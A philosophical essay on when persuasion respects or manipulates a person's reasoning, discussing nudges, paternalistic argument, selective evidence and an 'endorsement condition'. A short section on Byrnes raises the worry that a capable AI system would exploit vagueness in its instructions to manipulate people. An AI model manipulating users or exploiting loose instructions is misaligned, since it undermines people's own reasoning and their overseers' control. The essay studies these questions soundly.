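Suppose a nurse whom Theo trusts tells him that the vaccine is safe, and he believes her, though she has given him no evidence beyond her word. Marušić and White distinguish two ways of responding to what someone says. If a remorseful partner promises never to betray your trust again, you can believe them, or you can consider what they are like and estimate a 60 percent chance that they will keep their word. You take the participant stance only in the first case. Following the philosopher Tyler Burge, Marušić and White hold that we are entitled to believe what people tell us unless we have a special reason for doubt, because a person's word passes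 on the rational support for what they think.

Hilary Kornblith has argued against this approach to testimony, but the second premise can hold whether or not he is right. If the nurse's word is merely evidence, Theo reasons from it as he would from other evidence. If it is something more, he relies on her reasoning as well as his own. In both cases he decides whether to trust her, and he can ask her why she thinks the vaccine is safe. Galley sees nothing wrong with relying in this way on a botanist, or on a petrol station attendant who gives directions. Deference is more troubling about beliefs that shape who a person is, such as moral beliefs or beliefs about which career to choose, because people have an interest in forming those beliefs themselves.

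The factory-farming film that McKenna describes gives reasons without stating them, and stating them would weaken it by drawing attention away from the images. Galley also allows that pictures can offer reasons, provided the persuader and the target both understand that the pictures are evidence meant to change the target's mind. This condition seems important because someone watching the film knows roughly what it is for, and can ask whether the farm is typical or who chose the shots. If a broadcaster inserted the same images into a cookery programme, too briefly for anyone to notice, viewers could not know what the images were for or ask these questions.

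Nudges are harder to classify. A nudge changes the setting in which people choose so that they will choose what is good for them. Opponents say that nudges threaten autonomy by bypassing reasoning, and defenders answer that this is inevitable, so it may as well benefit people. In *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* (2019), Neil Levy rejects the shared premise that nudges bypass reasoning. He argues that well-designed nudges present reasons to mental mechanisms whose function is to respond to such reasons. On this view, the threat to autonomy comes from refusing to nudge, which withholds good reasons for action.

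McKenna illustrates Levy's position with an employer who automatically enrols new staff in a pension scheme. By enrolling them, the employer implicitly recommends the scheme, without directly saying whether it is a good investment. Employees with reason to think their employer is not trying to exploit them therefore have some evidence that they should stay in. They can respond rationally to this evidence without consciously thinking about it, much as people do when they believe what someone tells them.

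Not every nudge recommends something. Thaler and Sunstein describe urinals with a picture of a fly inside, which gives men something to aim at and so reduces splashing. McKenna points out that the fly gives no reason to think that splashing is bad. Nudges can also target beliefs. In *The Possibility of Epistemic Nudging*, Grundmann considers people who do not respond to evidence, but whom others can nudge into true beliefs by triggering automatic mechanisms, including biases. If Mara did this to Theo, she would be settling the question for him, as the second premise describes, even though his new belief would be true.

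Levy's defence works for nudges like the pension scheme, but it leaves another problem. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, agrees that people can reason well when someone nudges them. Their rules of thumb are often good, and they can set a rule aside when they see a better way to reason. But a designer can take advantage of this competence by relying on people to guide themselves towards the designer's ends. For example, an employer who knows that staff treat the default pension as a recommendation might make the default whichever scheme pays the employer a commission. The staff would reason no worse than before. McKenna suspects that people resist nudging partly because its supporters seem to assume that if it is rational to respond to a nudge, nothing can be wrong with nudging.

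### When good reasons intrude

Tsai argues that offering someone good arguments can still be intrusive and insulting. In Tsai's example, Claire has just had offers from several law schools and philosophy PhD programmes, and has a month to decide. Peter doubts that she will consider everything she should, so that same evening he presents her with income statistics, placement data, labour market forecasts and testimonials about how each profession treats women. He is not open to her changing his mind.

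As Galley sets out the argument, rational persuasion is paternalistic if the persuader distrusts the target's capacity to gather and weigh evidence for her own good, conveys this distrust to her, and intrudes on her deliberation so that she cannot engage with the reasons independently. Peter does all three. Everything he says appeals to Claire's reasoning, but by setting the agenda on the first evening, he makes it harder for the decision to be fully hers.

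McKenna adds the case of Craig, who has a chronic medical condition. His doctor strongly favours assistive technology and spends a long time explaining why Craig should use a particular device. The doctor does not have the condition, so he can say little about the cost and inconvenience of the device or how it would fit into Craig's life. The doctor also decides which treatments Craig can get. His arguments are good, and Craig would be rational to accept them, but they come from someone with power over him and cover the question very unevenly.

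Philosophers who agree with Tsai that rational persuasion can be disrespectful disagree about why. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, a reply to Tsai, locates the wrong in acting against the agent's will, not in damaging the value of her life. Bondy (2024) argues that if rational persuasion is ever paternalistic, the paternalism is epistemic, meaning that the persuader interferes in someone's inquiry for the sake of what they will believe. The difference could matter in practice. If Claire had asked her father to tell her everything he knew that evening, he would not have acted against her will, but she might still have lost the chance to think about the choice by herself first.

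Galley thinks the case against Peter depends on features that aren't essential to rational persuasion. Distrust, for instance, comes in degrees. A persuader must think the other person has missed something, or there would be no point in persuading them, but Peter could have thought only that Claire might have overlooked a particular article. He could have presented it tentatively, as Tsai recommends, and been willing to hear her case for philosophy. He would then have met all three conditions to some degree without doing anything objectionable. This seems a fair correction to the conditions. It also suggests that Peter's mistake in the original conversation was giving Claire a great many reasons without letting her answer them.

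### Beliefs that do other work

Some beliefs matter to people for reasons other than their truth. Marshall, in *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful*, argues that trying to change such beliefs is prima facie disrespectful, meaning that it has features that make it disrespectful unless something defeats them. The argument concerns beliefs with two properties. A belief has commanding personal value if someone maintains it largely for personal reasons, such as staying close to a community. It is connected to epistemic esteem if the person or their friends think holding it shows good judgement. Theo's distrust of health agencies would have both properties if his friends shared it and he was proud of seeing through official assurances.

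Marshall argues that a persuader who wants to change such a belief has three options. Mara can ignore the belief's personal value to Theo and talk only about the vaccine, which is insensitive because she is interfering with something he relies on to keep his friends. She can tell him openly that he holds the view mainly to fit in, which is uncivil. Or she can shape her message around his need to belong without mentioning it. This is often the kindest and most effective approach, but Marshall counts it as manipulation because it uses that need to control him.

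The main example of manipulation comes from David Broockman and Joshua Kalla's experiments on door-to-door canvassing. In one technique, canvassers asked voters to recall a time when others had judged them for being different and relate it to the experience of transgender people. In another, they told a story about a member of a vulnerable group. They listened without judging and avoided confrontation. Conversations of about ten minutes moved opinion by several percentage points, and the effect lasted for months. Marshall objects that the canvassers appeared open-minded although they had a fixed goal, and that they didn't disclose their training in how stories lower people's defences. Canvassers could probably use the same technique for the opposite cause.

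How often the problem arises is an empirical question. Marshall cites a large replication that found a robust effect of social identity on how people evaluate evidence, but also work by Alexander Coppock suggesting that information can shift political views slightly, whatever side people are on. The argument does not make persuasion generally impermissible, but it implies that a persuader with good enough reasons to go ahead may still owe something afterwards. Marshall compares this to hiding the car keys of a cousin who plans to drive to a white supremacist convention and has dared you to stop him. You might be justified in hiding them and still owe him an apology.

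The charge of insensitivity seems the least relevant to epistemic agency. Marshall uses "agency" for any activity guided by an aim, even scratching an itch, so it includes keeping up a belief for companionship. But someone who keeps a belief for that reason is not exercising epistemic agency. A persuader who talks only about the evidence may be unkind to him, but she is still treating him as a reasoner. The uncivil persuader, who openly explains his belief away, and the manipulative one, who covertly works on its causes, have both moved towards the objective stance.

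One way to avoid the choice, Marshall suggests, is to aim lower, for example by asking Theo to accept only that there is some evidence for the vaccine's safety. Another is to talk without trying to change anyone's mind. The blues musician Daryl Davis approached the Ku Klux Klan leader Roger Kelly because he wanted to understand Kelly's racist views. They talked for years, and Kelly eventually left the Klan. Such conversations take a lot of time, and they stop being respectful if the curiosity is fake.

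### Asking before arguing

If arguments can intrude, perhaps a persuader should ask permission first. Stevens and Casey take this idea seriously in *Asking before Arguing?* because once you have understood an argument, you cannot directly control what it does to your beliefs. The person who gives it chooses what to say, to whom and when. Your main protection is to choose what you listen to, and you may have good reason to refuse. In one of their examples, someone refuses to hear evidence of a partner's infidelity because oppressive laws make it impossible to leave.

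A general duty to ask permission before influencing someone's beliefs would nonetheless be absurd. If Mara asks Theo whether he wants to hear an argument for vaccination, she tells him that such an argument exists, which may itself affect what he believes. She would therefore need permission to ask for permission. Stories, opinions and expressions of emotion also affect beliefs, so nearly everyone would have to stay silent.

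Stevens and Casey also think that arguments contain a safeguard that other kinds of communication lack. Presenting something as a reason puts pressure on listeners, since people think they ought to accept what good reasons support. But everyone knows that purported reasons can be bad, so listeners also have "due notice" that they should examine the argument. A story can change someone's mind just as much without this notice. For most everyday arguments, such as whether to wear a coat in the rain, the notice is enough protection.

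The notice does little good if the listener is too upset to think, as when someone argues about where an ageing mother should live just after she has gone into hospital. It is also weak when the argument supports something the listener already believes, because people tend not to scrutinise such arguments. Some arguments are also momentous, meaning they directly concern a person's identity, worldview or central projects. An argument about God's existence may be momentous for a believer troubled by doubts but mundane for a comfortable agnostic. Stevens and Casey think a persuader who suspects an argument is momentous should ask before making it, unless there are stronger moral reasons to go ahead. Since listeners know better than anyone what is momentous for them, a persuader should normally stop when a listener says they don't want to hear more.

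### Staying silent out of distrust

Galley argues that saying nothing, which may seem the safest choice, can be just as disrespectful as persuading someone in the wrong way. In one example, David, a professor on his way to lecture about vaccine misinformation, stops at a diner and talks to a waitress named Rebecca. She is five months pregnant and plans to refuse all vaccines for her child because she believes the government has falsified the science to control people. David has the evidence ready, but he decides that Rebecca is incapable of weighing it and keeps quiet.

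Galley draws on Seana Shiffrin to explain how this can be paternalism even though David does not interfere with anything and isn't acting for Rebecca's benefit. Shiffrin argues that omissions can be paternalistic and that paternalism need not aim at the other person's good. In one of her examples, someone refuses to help with a friend's carpentry because she thinks he relies on others too much. She would engage his judgement if she told him so and persuaded him to do the work himself, but by flatly refusing she substitutes her own. David likewise replaces Rebecca's judgement with his when he decides that the evidence would be wasted on her, and in doing so he takes the objective stance. Galley thinks he should instead assume that she has made a mistake, perhaps by relying on poor sources, and that she could correct it.

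This obligation is only prima facie, and it concerns David's motive. He could respectfully say nothing because Rebecca had six tables to serve, because he didn't know enough about vaccines, or because he thought their worldviews were too far apart for argument to help. He also wouldn't have to engage with someone whose views were so hostile to him that doing so would cause him real distress. These exceptions make the obligation more reasonable but harder to enforce, since other people can't easily tell whether he is silent out of contempt or consideration.

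Peter talks too much and David says nothing, for much the same reason. Peter doubts his daughter's ability to think the question through, and David doubts Rebecca's. A rule about when to speak would not address that doubt. Rebecca is pregnant, so an argument about vaccinating her child is probably momentous for her, and David has reason to ask before giving it. If he asked whether she would like to hear why he disagrees, he would be treating her as someone who can assess his reasons and can also decline to.

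### Which kinds of participation count

In these cases, the form of the influence matters less than what the target can do with it. To take part in someone's reasoning, a persuader has to give them something they can weigh. A trusted person's word, a film and an honest default can all provide this, but a picture of a fly in a urinal cannot. The target also needs a real chance to question what they have been given, compare it with other considerations and respond. Peter's statistics are good reasons, but the way he delivers them gives Claire very little chance to respond.

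It is less clear whether a persuader must also share the reasons she offers. Galley is wary of "pandering", or appealing to what the listener already cares about, because it suggests some distrust of their judgement. For example, someone might urge a listener to become a vegetarian by showing how eating meat affects something that already concerns them. But it is hard to see how anyone could take part in another person's reasoning without starting from something that person accepts. Mara could tell Theo about a neighbour's experience because it is the kind of evidence he uses, and then listen to what he concludes from it. She would be taking part in his reasoning, though not sharing it in the way that Marušić and White describe.

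Mara could also do this after phoning ten neighbours and choosing the happiest report. Theo could take a week to think about it, talk to the neighbour himself and get an honest answer to every question he asked, but he would have no reason to ask about the other nine calls. Mara would have taken part in his reasoning and let him finish it. Whether she had treated him with respect would still depend on whether he could approve of how she chose the story.

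## What the target must endorse

Theo would probably object if he found out about the other nine calls. When he asks around, a good report is evidence because he might have heard a bad one instead, and Mara had made sure he wouldn't hear one.

Suppose Theo starts out 50 percent confident that the vaccine is safe. He thinks nine people in ten would report feeling fine if it were safe, but only half would if it were not. A happy report from a neighbour he met by chance should raise his confidence to about 64 percent. If someone phones ten neighbours and passes on the happiest report, his confidence should hardly change, because at least one of the ten would almost certainly feel fine either way. Mara's story changes his mind because he treats it as a chance report, though by his own standards it should hardly affect his confidence.

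To explain what is wrong with this, the argument for participation needs two more steps:

4. People reason by standards they accept, so influence that works only by breaching those standards is not part of their reasoning.
5. So the persuader must take part in the target's reasoning in a way the target would endorse.

### From standards to endorsement

Standards separate reasoning from a string of associations. A song might remind Theo of his grandmother and then of hospitals without his thinking that it supports any conclusion about hospitals. But he thinks a neighbour's report supports a conclusion about the vaccine, because he accepts honest people's first-hand reports as evidence. Cardiff University's *In persuasion, ignore style at your peril* calls a person's structured way of handling evidence an epistemic style, and compares a persuader who ignores it to a football team that ignores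 how its opponents play. This advice is about being effective, and a persuader who understands Theo's style can also use it to mislead him, as Mara did.

The word "only" in premise 4 is important. If all ten neighbours had been equally happy, Mara would still have picked one story out of ten, but Theo would have been at least as confident after hearing them all. He might find her calls high-handed, but he could not complain that her selection had misled him.

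Massimo Renzo's account of manipulation supports the premise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Renzo holds that a manipulator exploits people's capacity for agency to undermine their efforts to respond adequately to their reasons. This can happen even when they do what they have reason to do, if they do it for the wrong reason. Theo similarly reaches a true belief because of a report that barely supports it. A worry raised in the encyclopedia about such accounts is that "reason" can mean many things, including what objectively counts in favour of something and what the person takes to count. Premise 4 settles which meaning applies by appealing to the target's own standards.

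People also violate their own standards without any help. Theo might remember one dramatic story and forget five dull ones, and he would still be reasoning, though badly. So his thinking can go wrong and still be his own. The premise is more plausible as a claim about the persuader's contribution. If Mara relies on a lapse that Theo would correct if he noticed it, the reasoning is still his, but she is not contributing to it.

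Premise 5 goes further than premise 4 by requiring the person's approval as well as no breach of their standards. The two are connected because somebody has to judge whether a breach has occurred. Mara might decide that she has respected Theo's standards, since he often says that one good source is enough. But if it is up to Theo to decide what he believes, it is also up to him to decide how his standards apply to a new case, and he does so when he approves or disapproves of what she did.

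The approval that matters, however, is the one he would give as someone trying to find out whether the vaccine is safe. He might object to the story because he is feuding with that neighbour, or forgive his sister anything because he is fond of her, but neither reaction has much to do with his epistemic agency.

No philosopher appears to have stated this account under the name "endorsement-based". Its participation requirement owes most to Strawson and to Marušić and White. Its endorsement condition draws on Kant's ideas about consent and Catherine Elgin's ideas about the principles people reason by. In the literature on manipulation, the most similar test may be the one in Robert Goodin's 1980 book *Manipulatory Politics*. Goodin asks whether an interference is deceptive and whether it is contrary to the "putative will" of the people subject to it. That phrase leaves open, among other things,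 what their will must concern, when they must have it, and whether it is their present will or a better-informed one.

### What exactly the target endorses

Theo does not have to endorse Mara's conclusion for her persuasion to be respectful. If he had to endorse it beforehand, she could never respectfully try to change his mind. If endorsing it afterwards were enough, any trick that persuaded him would count as respectful.

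The target must endorse Mara's method, which includes how she found the reason, why she chose it and how she presented it. Accepting the reason is not enough, and neither is endorsing the standard she appeals to. He believes in listening to first-hand reports, but he can still object to her method, just as someone who believes in elections can object to how officials ran a particular one.

A method can be described in many ways. In her 1985 essay "Between Consenting Adults", the philosopher Onora O'Neill points out that people consent to a proposal only under some description of it, and might refuse the same proposal under another. Mara's method can be truthfully described as telling Theo about a neighbour, or as telling him about the happiest of ten neighbours. He would probably approve of it only under the first, less informative description. The description he must endorse need not include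 every detail, such as the make of the phone she used, but it must include any that would change how much weight he gives the reason or how far he trusts the person offering it.

What the target must endorse often includes the persuader's purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a surgeon who can describe an operation as having a 90 percent survival rate or a 10 percent fatality rate. Some evidence suggests that patients who hear the survival rate are more likely to choose the operation. Most patients would regard the two figures as the same information, so by their own standards the wording should not affect their decision. Suppose one surgeon mentions only the survival rate because he wants the patient to agree. Another mentions it first because the patient is panicking, and gives the fatality rate once she is calm enough to take it in. A patient who learned what each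 surgeon was doing might well thank the second and object to the first, even if the first sincerely believed that the operation was best for her.

### Actual endorsement and possible consent

A persuader could describe a method to Theo and ask whether he approves, but can't do this every time, for the reasons that Stevens and Casey give against a general duty to ask permission. What people actually approve of also includes their bad habits. Larson, in *Responsibility to Reflect*, imagines someone who reads a book about Clifford the Big Red Dog and concludes that dogs can grow to more than 20 feet tall. His friends explain that he shouldn't take facts from that sort of book. If only methods he already approves of were respectful, his friends would have to argue from picture books or leave him in error. Someone could also deceive him with another picture book, and he would approve of the method.

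Kant offers a different way of thinking about consent in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals*, where he discusses a man who borrows money on a promise he does not intend to keep. The lender cannot agree to this treatment because he doesn't know it is happening. Christine Korsgaard takes this quite literally in "The Right to Lie" (1986). She argues that to be in a position to assent at all, a person must know what is happening, which deception prevents, and have some power over it, which coercion prevents. She considers a lender who sees through the false promise but hands over the money anyway because he wants the borrower to have it. He still hasn't accepted the false promise, but has in effect made a gift.

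O'Neill likewise argues that treating others as persons depends more on making it possible for them to consent or dissent than on what they actually agree to, or would agree to if they were fully rational.

Kant's example is about money, not belief. In *Kant on Epistemic Autonomy*, Cohen argues that Kant's demand for autonomy applies to believing as well as willing, though she grants that there are many reasons to be suspicious of this extension. Her thesis is about how people should govern their own beliefs. It implies a duty for persuaders only if we add that it is wrong to interfere with how other people govern theirs, which is roughly premise 1 of the argument for participation.

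Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, applies the idea of consent to argument. He holds that when we try to influence people, we should do so with their consent, or at least in ways we expect they would consent to. People usually argue under shared expectations, which Richard Johannesen calls an "implied agreement". Persuaders tend to present themselves as frank and well informed because this makes their case more convincing. Breakey thinks that a persuader who gives this impression while holding something back disregards the other person's consent. He also proposes a "sunlight test", which a practice fails if it can work only without the other person's understanding and consent.

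Possible consent and the endorsement condition would both count against Mara's use of the happiest story, but they can conflict. If she waits until Theo has slept well to raise the subject, he can't consent to a tactic he doesn't know about, though he would surely endorse it. If she nags him openly every evening, his consent is possible because he knows what she is doing and can leave the room, but he would not endorse the nagging as a way of helping him think. The sunlight test can also be too strict. A tutor might defend a view she rejects without telling her student, because the student will argue harder against someone who seems to mean it. Announcing the exercise would defeat much of its purpose, yet many students would approve when they found out. So it seems better to follow the second half of Breakey's principle and ask what the target would approve of if they knew about the tactic.

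Asking whether Theo would endorse Mara's influence is a way to find out whether it fits the standards by which he reasons. One might object that hypothetical endorsement has no moral force, since, as Ronald Dworkin remarked, a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. That would be a problem if the endorsement were meant to replace Theo's permission where Mara needs it, but it isn't. If Theo says that he doesn't want to talk about vaccines, Mara can't overrule him on the grounds that he would have endorsed her argument.

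### Before, during or after

A person's later approval of an influence is a poor test of it, because successful indoctrination also produces approval. Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, notes that a brainwashed person would by definition be very happy to have been brainwashed. He concludes that people should ideally judge whether an influence is good before it happens. Suppose Theo's sister Mara sent him on a retreat that wore him down until he believed she was always right about medicine. He would approve of the retreat because she had chosen it. Less thorough indoctrination might leave him with enough doubt to object, so the test would favour the thorough kind. Later disapproval is somewhat better evidence, since it is harder to explain as an effect of the influence.

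Approval during the event has a similar weakness. Someone in an excited crowd may welcome the excitement partly because the crowd has already impaired their ability to judge it.

Approval beforehand avoids both problems, and it can cover things that the target doesn't yet know. In Breakey's example, courts keep certain evidence of a defendant's past misconduct from jurors but tell them that there are rules excluding such evidence. Jurors can approve of these rules without learning what the court has withheld. Learning it would defeat the rules' purpose. Advance approval has limits, however. In the discussion beneath Byrnes's essay, one commenter suggests that consenting to manipulation in advance, as people do with therapy or life coaching, can turn it into guidance. Another replies that the number of people who later feel manipulated by their coach or therapist is far from zero. People who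 agree to therapy are predicting that the changes will do them good, which doesn't mean they approve of everything the therapist might do.

A bigger difficulty is that requiring approval beforehand seems to rule out learning new standards. Before Theo understands why medical trials use a control group, he may find an argument that depends on one unconvincing. But a teacher could begin with something he does accept, such as that most people get over a cold without medicine. From this he could see that recovering after taking a medicine is weak evidence that the medicine worked, and then that it helps to compare people who took it with people who didn't. He could assess each step by standards he already had when he reached it. So approval can come partway through the process, as long as it does not depend on the change it is supposed to justify.

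Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle offers a more exact way to express trust in a process that will change one's mind. Where *A* is a claim and *r* is a degree of confidence, the principle requires that

P_now(*A* | P_later(*A*) = *r*) = *r*

If Theo supposes that he will later be 90 percent confident that the vaccine is safe, then on that supposition he should be 90 percent confident now. This principle has well-known exceptions, because people expect to forget things and don't trust the opinions they will have when drunk. Another commenter on Byrnes's essay defines legitimate changes of opinion as those that follow the principle, but accepts that the definition is only a convenient label and does not explain what makes a change legitimate.

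The principle at least lets us assess a method without assessing its conclusion. Theo might defer in advance to the opinion he would hold after a good statistics course. With the figures used earlier, Mara's story would leave him 64 percent confident. But if he knew beforehand how she would choose the story, and supposed that it would leave him at 64 percent, his confidence would still be almost exactly 50 percent, so he would not trust the opinion her method would give him.

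### The person as they are, or an improved version

The endorsement condition asks what Theo would endorse if he knew what Mara did. Idealising him further, so that he has all the evidence and never makes a mistake, could license almost anything. An ideal Theo would know that the vaccine was safe, so he might be glad for his sister to use a misleading story, or even a drug, to bring his actual self to the truth. Mara would also have to decide what the ideal Theo believes, and she would naturally give him her own opinions. Isaiah Berlin gave a similar warning in 1958, that people who claim to know someone's "real" self can bully the actual person in its name.

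Byrnes considers a version of this proposal in which an influence is counsel if it moves someone towards the conclusions they would reach with unlimited time and good conditions for reflection, and manipulation if it moves them away. He thinks the idea is worth considering but has several doubts. Such reflection may have no well-defined result, a person who reflected for ever might go mad, and it is unclear how many people would end up with true beliefs. Another problem is that the proposal classifies an influence only by where it leads. If Theo would conclude after such reflection that the vaccine was safe, drugging him into that belief would count as counsel.

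Catherine Elgin's work suggests a more modest kind of improvement. Elgin holds that people should reason only from beliefs and principles that they could advocate and endorse among epistemic equals. Larson calls this the Epistemic Imperative and explains how Elgin derives it from counterparts of Kant's three formulations of the categorical imperative. First, people should accept a consideration only if it would be universally acceptable. Second, because they may assume that everyone thinks as they do, they should find out how it looks from their peers' perspectives. Third, because a majority can be wrong, they should use only what they could endorse as a legislating member of a "realm of ends", where members must support their claims with reasons that might convince the others.

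Elgin's requirement governs how people reason for themselves, whereas the endorsement condition governs what a persuader does to someone else. If Mara applied Elgin's requirement to her own conduct, she could hardly defend to fellow inquirers her choice of the happiest story. But the result depends on who counts as her equals, since a room full of health campaigners might all accept a technique that Theo would object to. The requirement protects him only if he is one of the equals, because then they have to answer his objection and can't just outvote him. So a persuader has to count the target among her equals.

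Elgin also separates what people go along with from what they endorse on reflection. Larson illustrates this with two believers. One grew up in a religion and reasons from its tenets but cannot explain why they are a sound basis for inference. The other encountered the same religion as an adult, thought about each tenet and took her questions to religious officials. They share a belief, but only the convert has what Larson calls second-order endorsement of using it as a basis for inference.

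We can sort Theo's standards in a similar way. He would probably defend his reliance on first-hand reports if questioned. He may also tend to believe whoever sounds most confident, and he might disown this habit as soon as someone pointed it out. Mara should not exploit the habit, even if he is content with it now. This answers Werner's worry about many irrationally submissive or guilt-prone people, who would not defend those tendencies if they saw them clearly.

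Requiring Theo to justify every standard he uses would be too demanding. Few people could say why they trust their memories, but they are still entitled to rely on them. It is enough that Theo would keep the standard after someone challenged it. He also need not have worked it out alone. The MIT Press Podcast's *Catherine Elgin, "Epistemic Ecology" (MIT Press, 2025)* (2026) describes Elgin's more recent model, in which people correct themselves by standards that their community endorses, and autonomy and dependence on others strengthen each other.

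Some people would still defend their submissiveness when challenged, perhaps because they think obedience is a virtue. The endorsement condition does not protect them from someone who exploits their deference. The participation requirement may help, because a person who believes whatever she is told has little chance to carry her own reasoning through. But exploiting her may also be wrong for reasons that have nothing to do with her standards.

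### Whether counsel and manipulation differ in principle

All of this assumes that a person's standards are settled enough to judge an influence by. Byrnes doubts that they are. He is trying to work out how to design an AI system that can talk to people without manipulating them, and his current guess is that there is no principled distinction between counsel and manipulation, or at least none useful for that purpose.

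Byrnes thinks people ordinarily consider someone manipulated when that person's action traces back to another person's free will and not to their own. This treats free will as uncaused, although everyone's wants and judgements result from their biology and surroundings. Whether people call an influence advice or manipulation then depends largely on whether they like it. Byrnes points out that books have titles like *How to Win Friends and Influence People*, never *How to Manipulate People into Liking You*. Appealing to the target's own judgement would not solve the problem, because an influencer could gradually change that judgement too.

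Even if every standard has causes that nobody chose, some ways of changing a standard may still be worse than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related point about nudges. Passengers in a packed subway car can't help bumping into one another, but this doesn't entitle one of them to shove a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* describes theories that base moral responsibility on people's capacities to assess, endorse and sustain their values. Defenders of these theories can accept that everyday influences often bypass such capacities, because they don't claim that this always removes responsibility. The endorsement condition doesn't require uncaused standards either. Theo got most of his standards from his upbringing, and he can still use them to judge what Mara did last week, as long as she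 didn't instil them in him for that purpose.

Another reply, from a commenter on Byrnes's essay, is that the outcome of honest advice depends on who receives it. A manipulator who wants everyone to love pink ponies will adjust the arguments until each listener does, so an observer can predict the result without knowing anything about the listener. To predict the result of honest advice, the observer would have to know something about the listener. This distinction helps with matters of taste but less with questions that have a right answer, because a good arithmetic teacher also adjusts her explanations to bring every pupil to the same answer.

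Gradual change remains a problem, because someone could lead Theo through a hundred small steps, each of which he would approve at the time, to a standard that would have horrified him at the start. One safeguard is to ask also whether he would have approved of the whole route if it had been described to him at the start. He would probably accept a course in which every lesson built on something he could check, but not a plan to wear away his suspicion of his sister. This test doesn't draw a sharp line, which may be a serious problem for Byrnes, who fears that a capable system would exploit any vagueness in its instructions. It is less serious for judging Mara, because there are clear cases on both sides and hers is one of them.

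### The most defensible version

With these choices made, the condition can be stated more exactly. Let A be the persuader, B the target, P the claim in dispute and R whatever A offers in support of it. A's use of R meets the endorsement condition if and only if B would approve of R affecting his belief about P in the way A intends, supposing that B:

1. knows how A found, chose and presented R, and why, in every respect that would change how much weight he gives R or how far he trusts A;
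2. judges as someone trying to find out about P, using standards that he had before R affected him and would keep after someone had challenged them;
3. still treats P as an open question.

When persuasion takes many steps, B must be able to approve of each step in this way, and also of the whole sequence as described at the start.

Because P must be treated as open, the truth of the conclusion cannot excuse the method. If Theo already knew that the vaccine was safe, he might not mind that nine reports were left out, since the omission would have misled nobody about anything important, but while he is still wondering whether it is safe, he needs to know about them.

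Mara could meet the condition by telling Theo what all ten neighbours said. She could also tell him that she had phoned ten people and was passing on the best report, although he would then have little reason to be impressed. Or she could have phoned only the neighbour he trusts most, without knowing what the neighbour would say, and reported the answer whatever it was. Theo would have no reason to object, because he might have phoned that neighbour himself.

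Mara can't always know what Theo would endorse, which was one of Noggle's reasons for rejecting the target's standards as a test. Breakey's principle offers a possible answer because it refers to what we expect the other person would consent to. If Mara has made a reasonable effort to understand how Theo thinks and still misjudges him, her method falls short of what he would endorse, but she deserves little blame. When she discovers the mistake, she should tell him how she chose the story so that he can reconsider how much weight to give it.

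## Cases where sincerity and endorsement come apart

Sincerity-based and endorsement-based accounts usually agree. Both forbid lying to make a sale, and both normally permit frankly explaining one's reasons to a willing listener. To choose between them, we need cases where one permits what the other forbids.

In the table below, a persuader is sincere if they meet Dowding and Oprea's two conditions by offering reasons they accept and honestly sharing what they consider relevant. The target endorses the method if the method meets the endorsement condition.

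| | The target would endorse the method | The target would not endorse the method |
|---|---|---|
| The persuader is sincere | Mara tells Theo what all ten neighbours said, because she thinks their reports are weak but real evidence. | Anna, who is discussing abortion with Bob, leaves out true facts that she thinks would mislead him. |
| The persuader is not sincere | An atheist argues for religious toleration from a Christian friend's beliefs, and tells him that she doesn't share them. | A seller tells customers that his junk food is nutritious, knowing that it is not. |

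The atheist is insincere only in the narrow sense that she argues from premises she does not accept. She deceives nobody, but arguing this way violates Dowding and Oprea's conditions.

### Anna and Bob

In Breakey's example, Anna, who is strongly pro-choice, is discussing abortion with Bob. She knows facts about fetal development that would probably make him wary of her position. She thinks that reaction would be a mistake, so she deliberately leaves those facts out. She might wonder what Bob could complain about, since he agreed to the discussion, her arguments are accurate and relevant, and she is leading him towards what she thinks is the truth.

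Breakey calls this rational manipulation. Where A is the persuader, B the target, X the thesis and Y the evidence that A leaves out, it has five conditions, which are necessary and sufficient:

1. Persuasive aim: A is trying to convince B of X.
2. Sincere thesis: A believes X and thinks that there are good reasons for it.
3. Misleading evidence: A has some accurate information or argument Y, and suspects that B might see it as important evidence against X.
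4. Deliberate suppression: A chooses not to mention Y, out of concern that it could mislead B into rejecting X.
5. Innocent expectations: B has no compelling reason to expect A to avoid mentioning Y in this way.

Anna's persuasion is rational because she gives what she considers a sound argument for a thesis she thinks any informed and careful person would accept. But she also manipulates Bob by predicting how he would reason and controlling what he knows without his noticing.

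These conditions excuse many omissions. Anna has no duty to search her memory for things that might trouble Bob. If she has ten minutes, she may spend them all on the arguments she finds strongest, though this excuse weakens over a long evening or a series of conversations. She may also leave the facts out because she knows that Bob already has them and can raise them himself, or to avoid a distraction, as long as she isn't trying to win. But if she mentions them in passing so that he will miss them, she is still suppressing them.

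Anna and Bob need not disagree. Breakey thinks rational manipulation is typically easier between people on the same side, because the discussion looks cooperative.

Bob would probably not endorse Anna's method. While he is making up his mind, he wants to hear anything he would count as evidence, and he would trust her less if he knew she was screening it. He might agree, after a long discussion, that the facts she left out are irrelevant. He would then have lost no good evidence, but he could still object that she had decided this for him. She also can't find out whether he would agree without telling him those facts.

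### Why Anna wrongs Bob

Breakey argues that Anna disrespects Bob's consent, epistemic autonomy and personal autonomy. The argument from consent relies on the impression of frankness that persuaders usually give. Breakey cites B. J. Diggs, who observed in 1964 that persuaders have a greater responsibility than people who only offer advice, because they presume to tell you what to believe. So Bob can reasonably assume that Anna has told him about anything important, and he hasn't agreed to a conversation in which she filters the evidence.

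Respecting Bob's epistemic autonomy means engaging with his capacity to think things through and respond to reasons. Anna assumes that he would reason badly about the facts, and quietly substitutes her own reasoning for his. Breakey accepts that Bob may gain a true belief this way, but the belief is fragile because Bob might come across the facts next week. Bob has also lost the chance to make a mistake and learn from it. If he discovers what Anna did, he will probably trust her less, even when she is right. In David Godden's terms, which Breakey adopts, Anna may have improved Bob's epistemic situation but worsened his epistemic agency. She has also lost the chance to learn from him that the facts matter more than she thinks.

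Bob's personal autonomy would be at stake even if Anna were right about how badly he reasons. Breakey argues that each person's reasoning is for governing their own life, so reasoning better than someone else doesn't give a person the right to govern that other person's life. If Bob votes on the basis of a belief that Anna engineered, his vote is less fully his own. Running one's own life also includes choosing what to learn and from whom.

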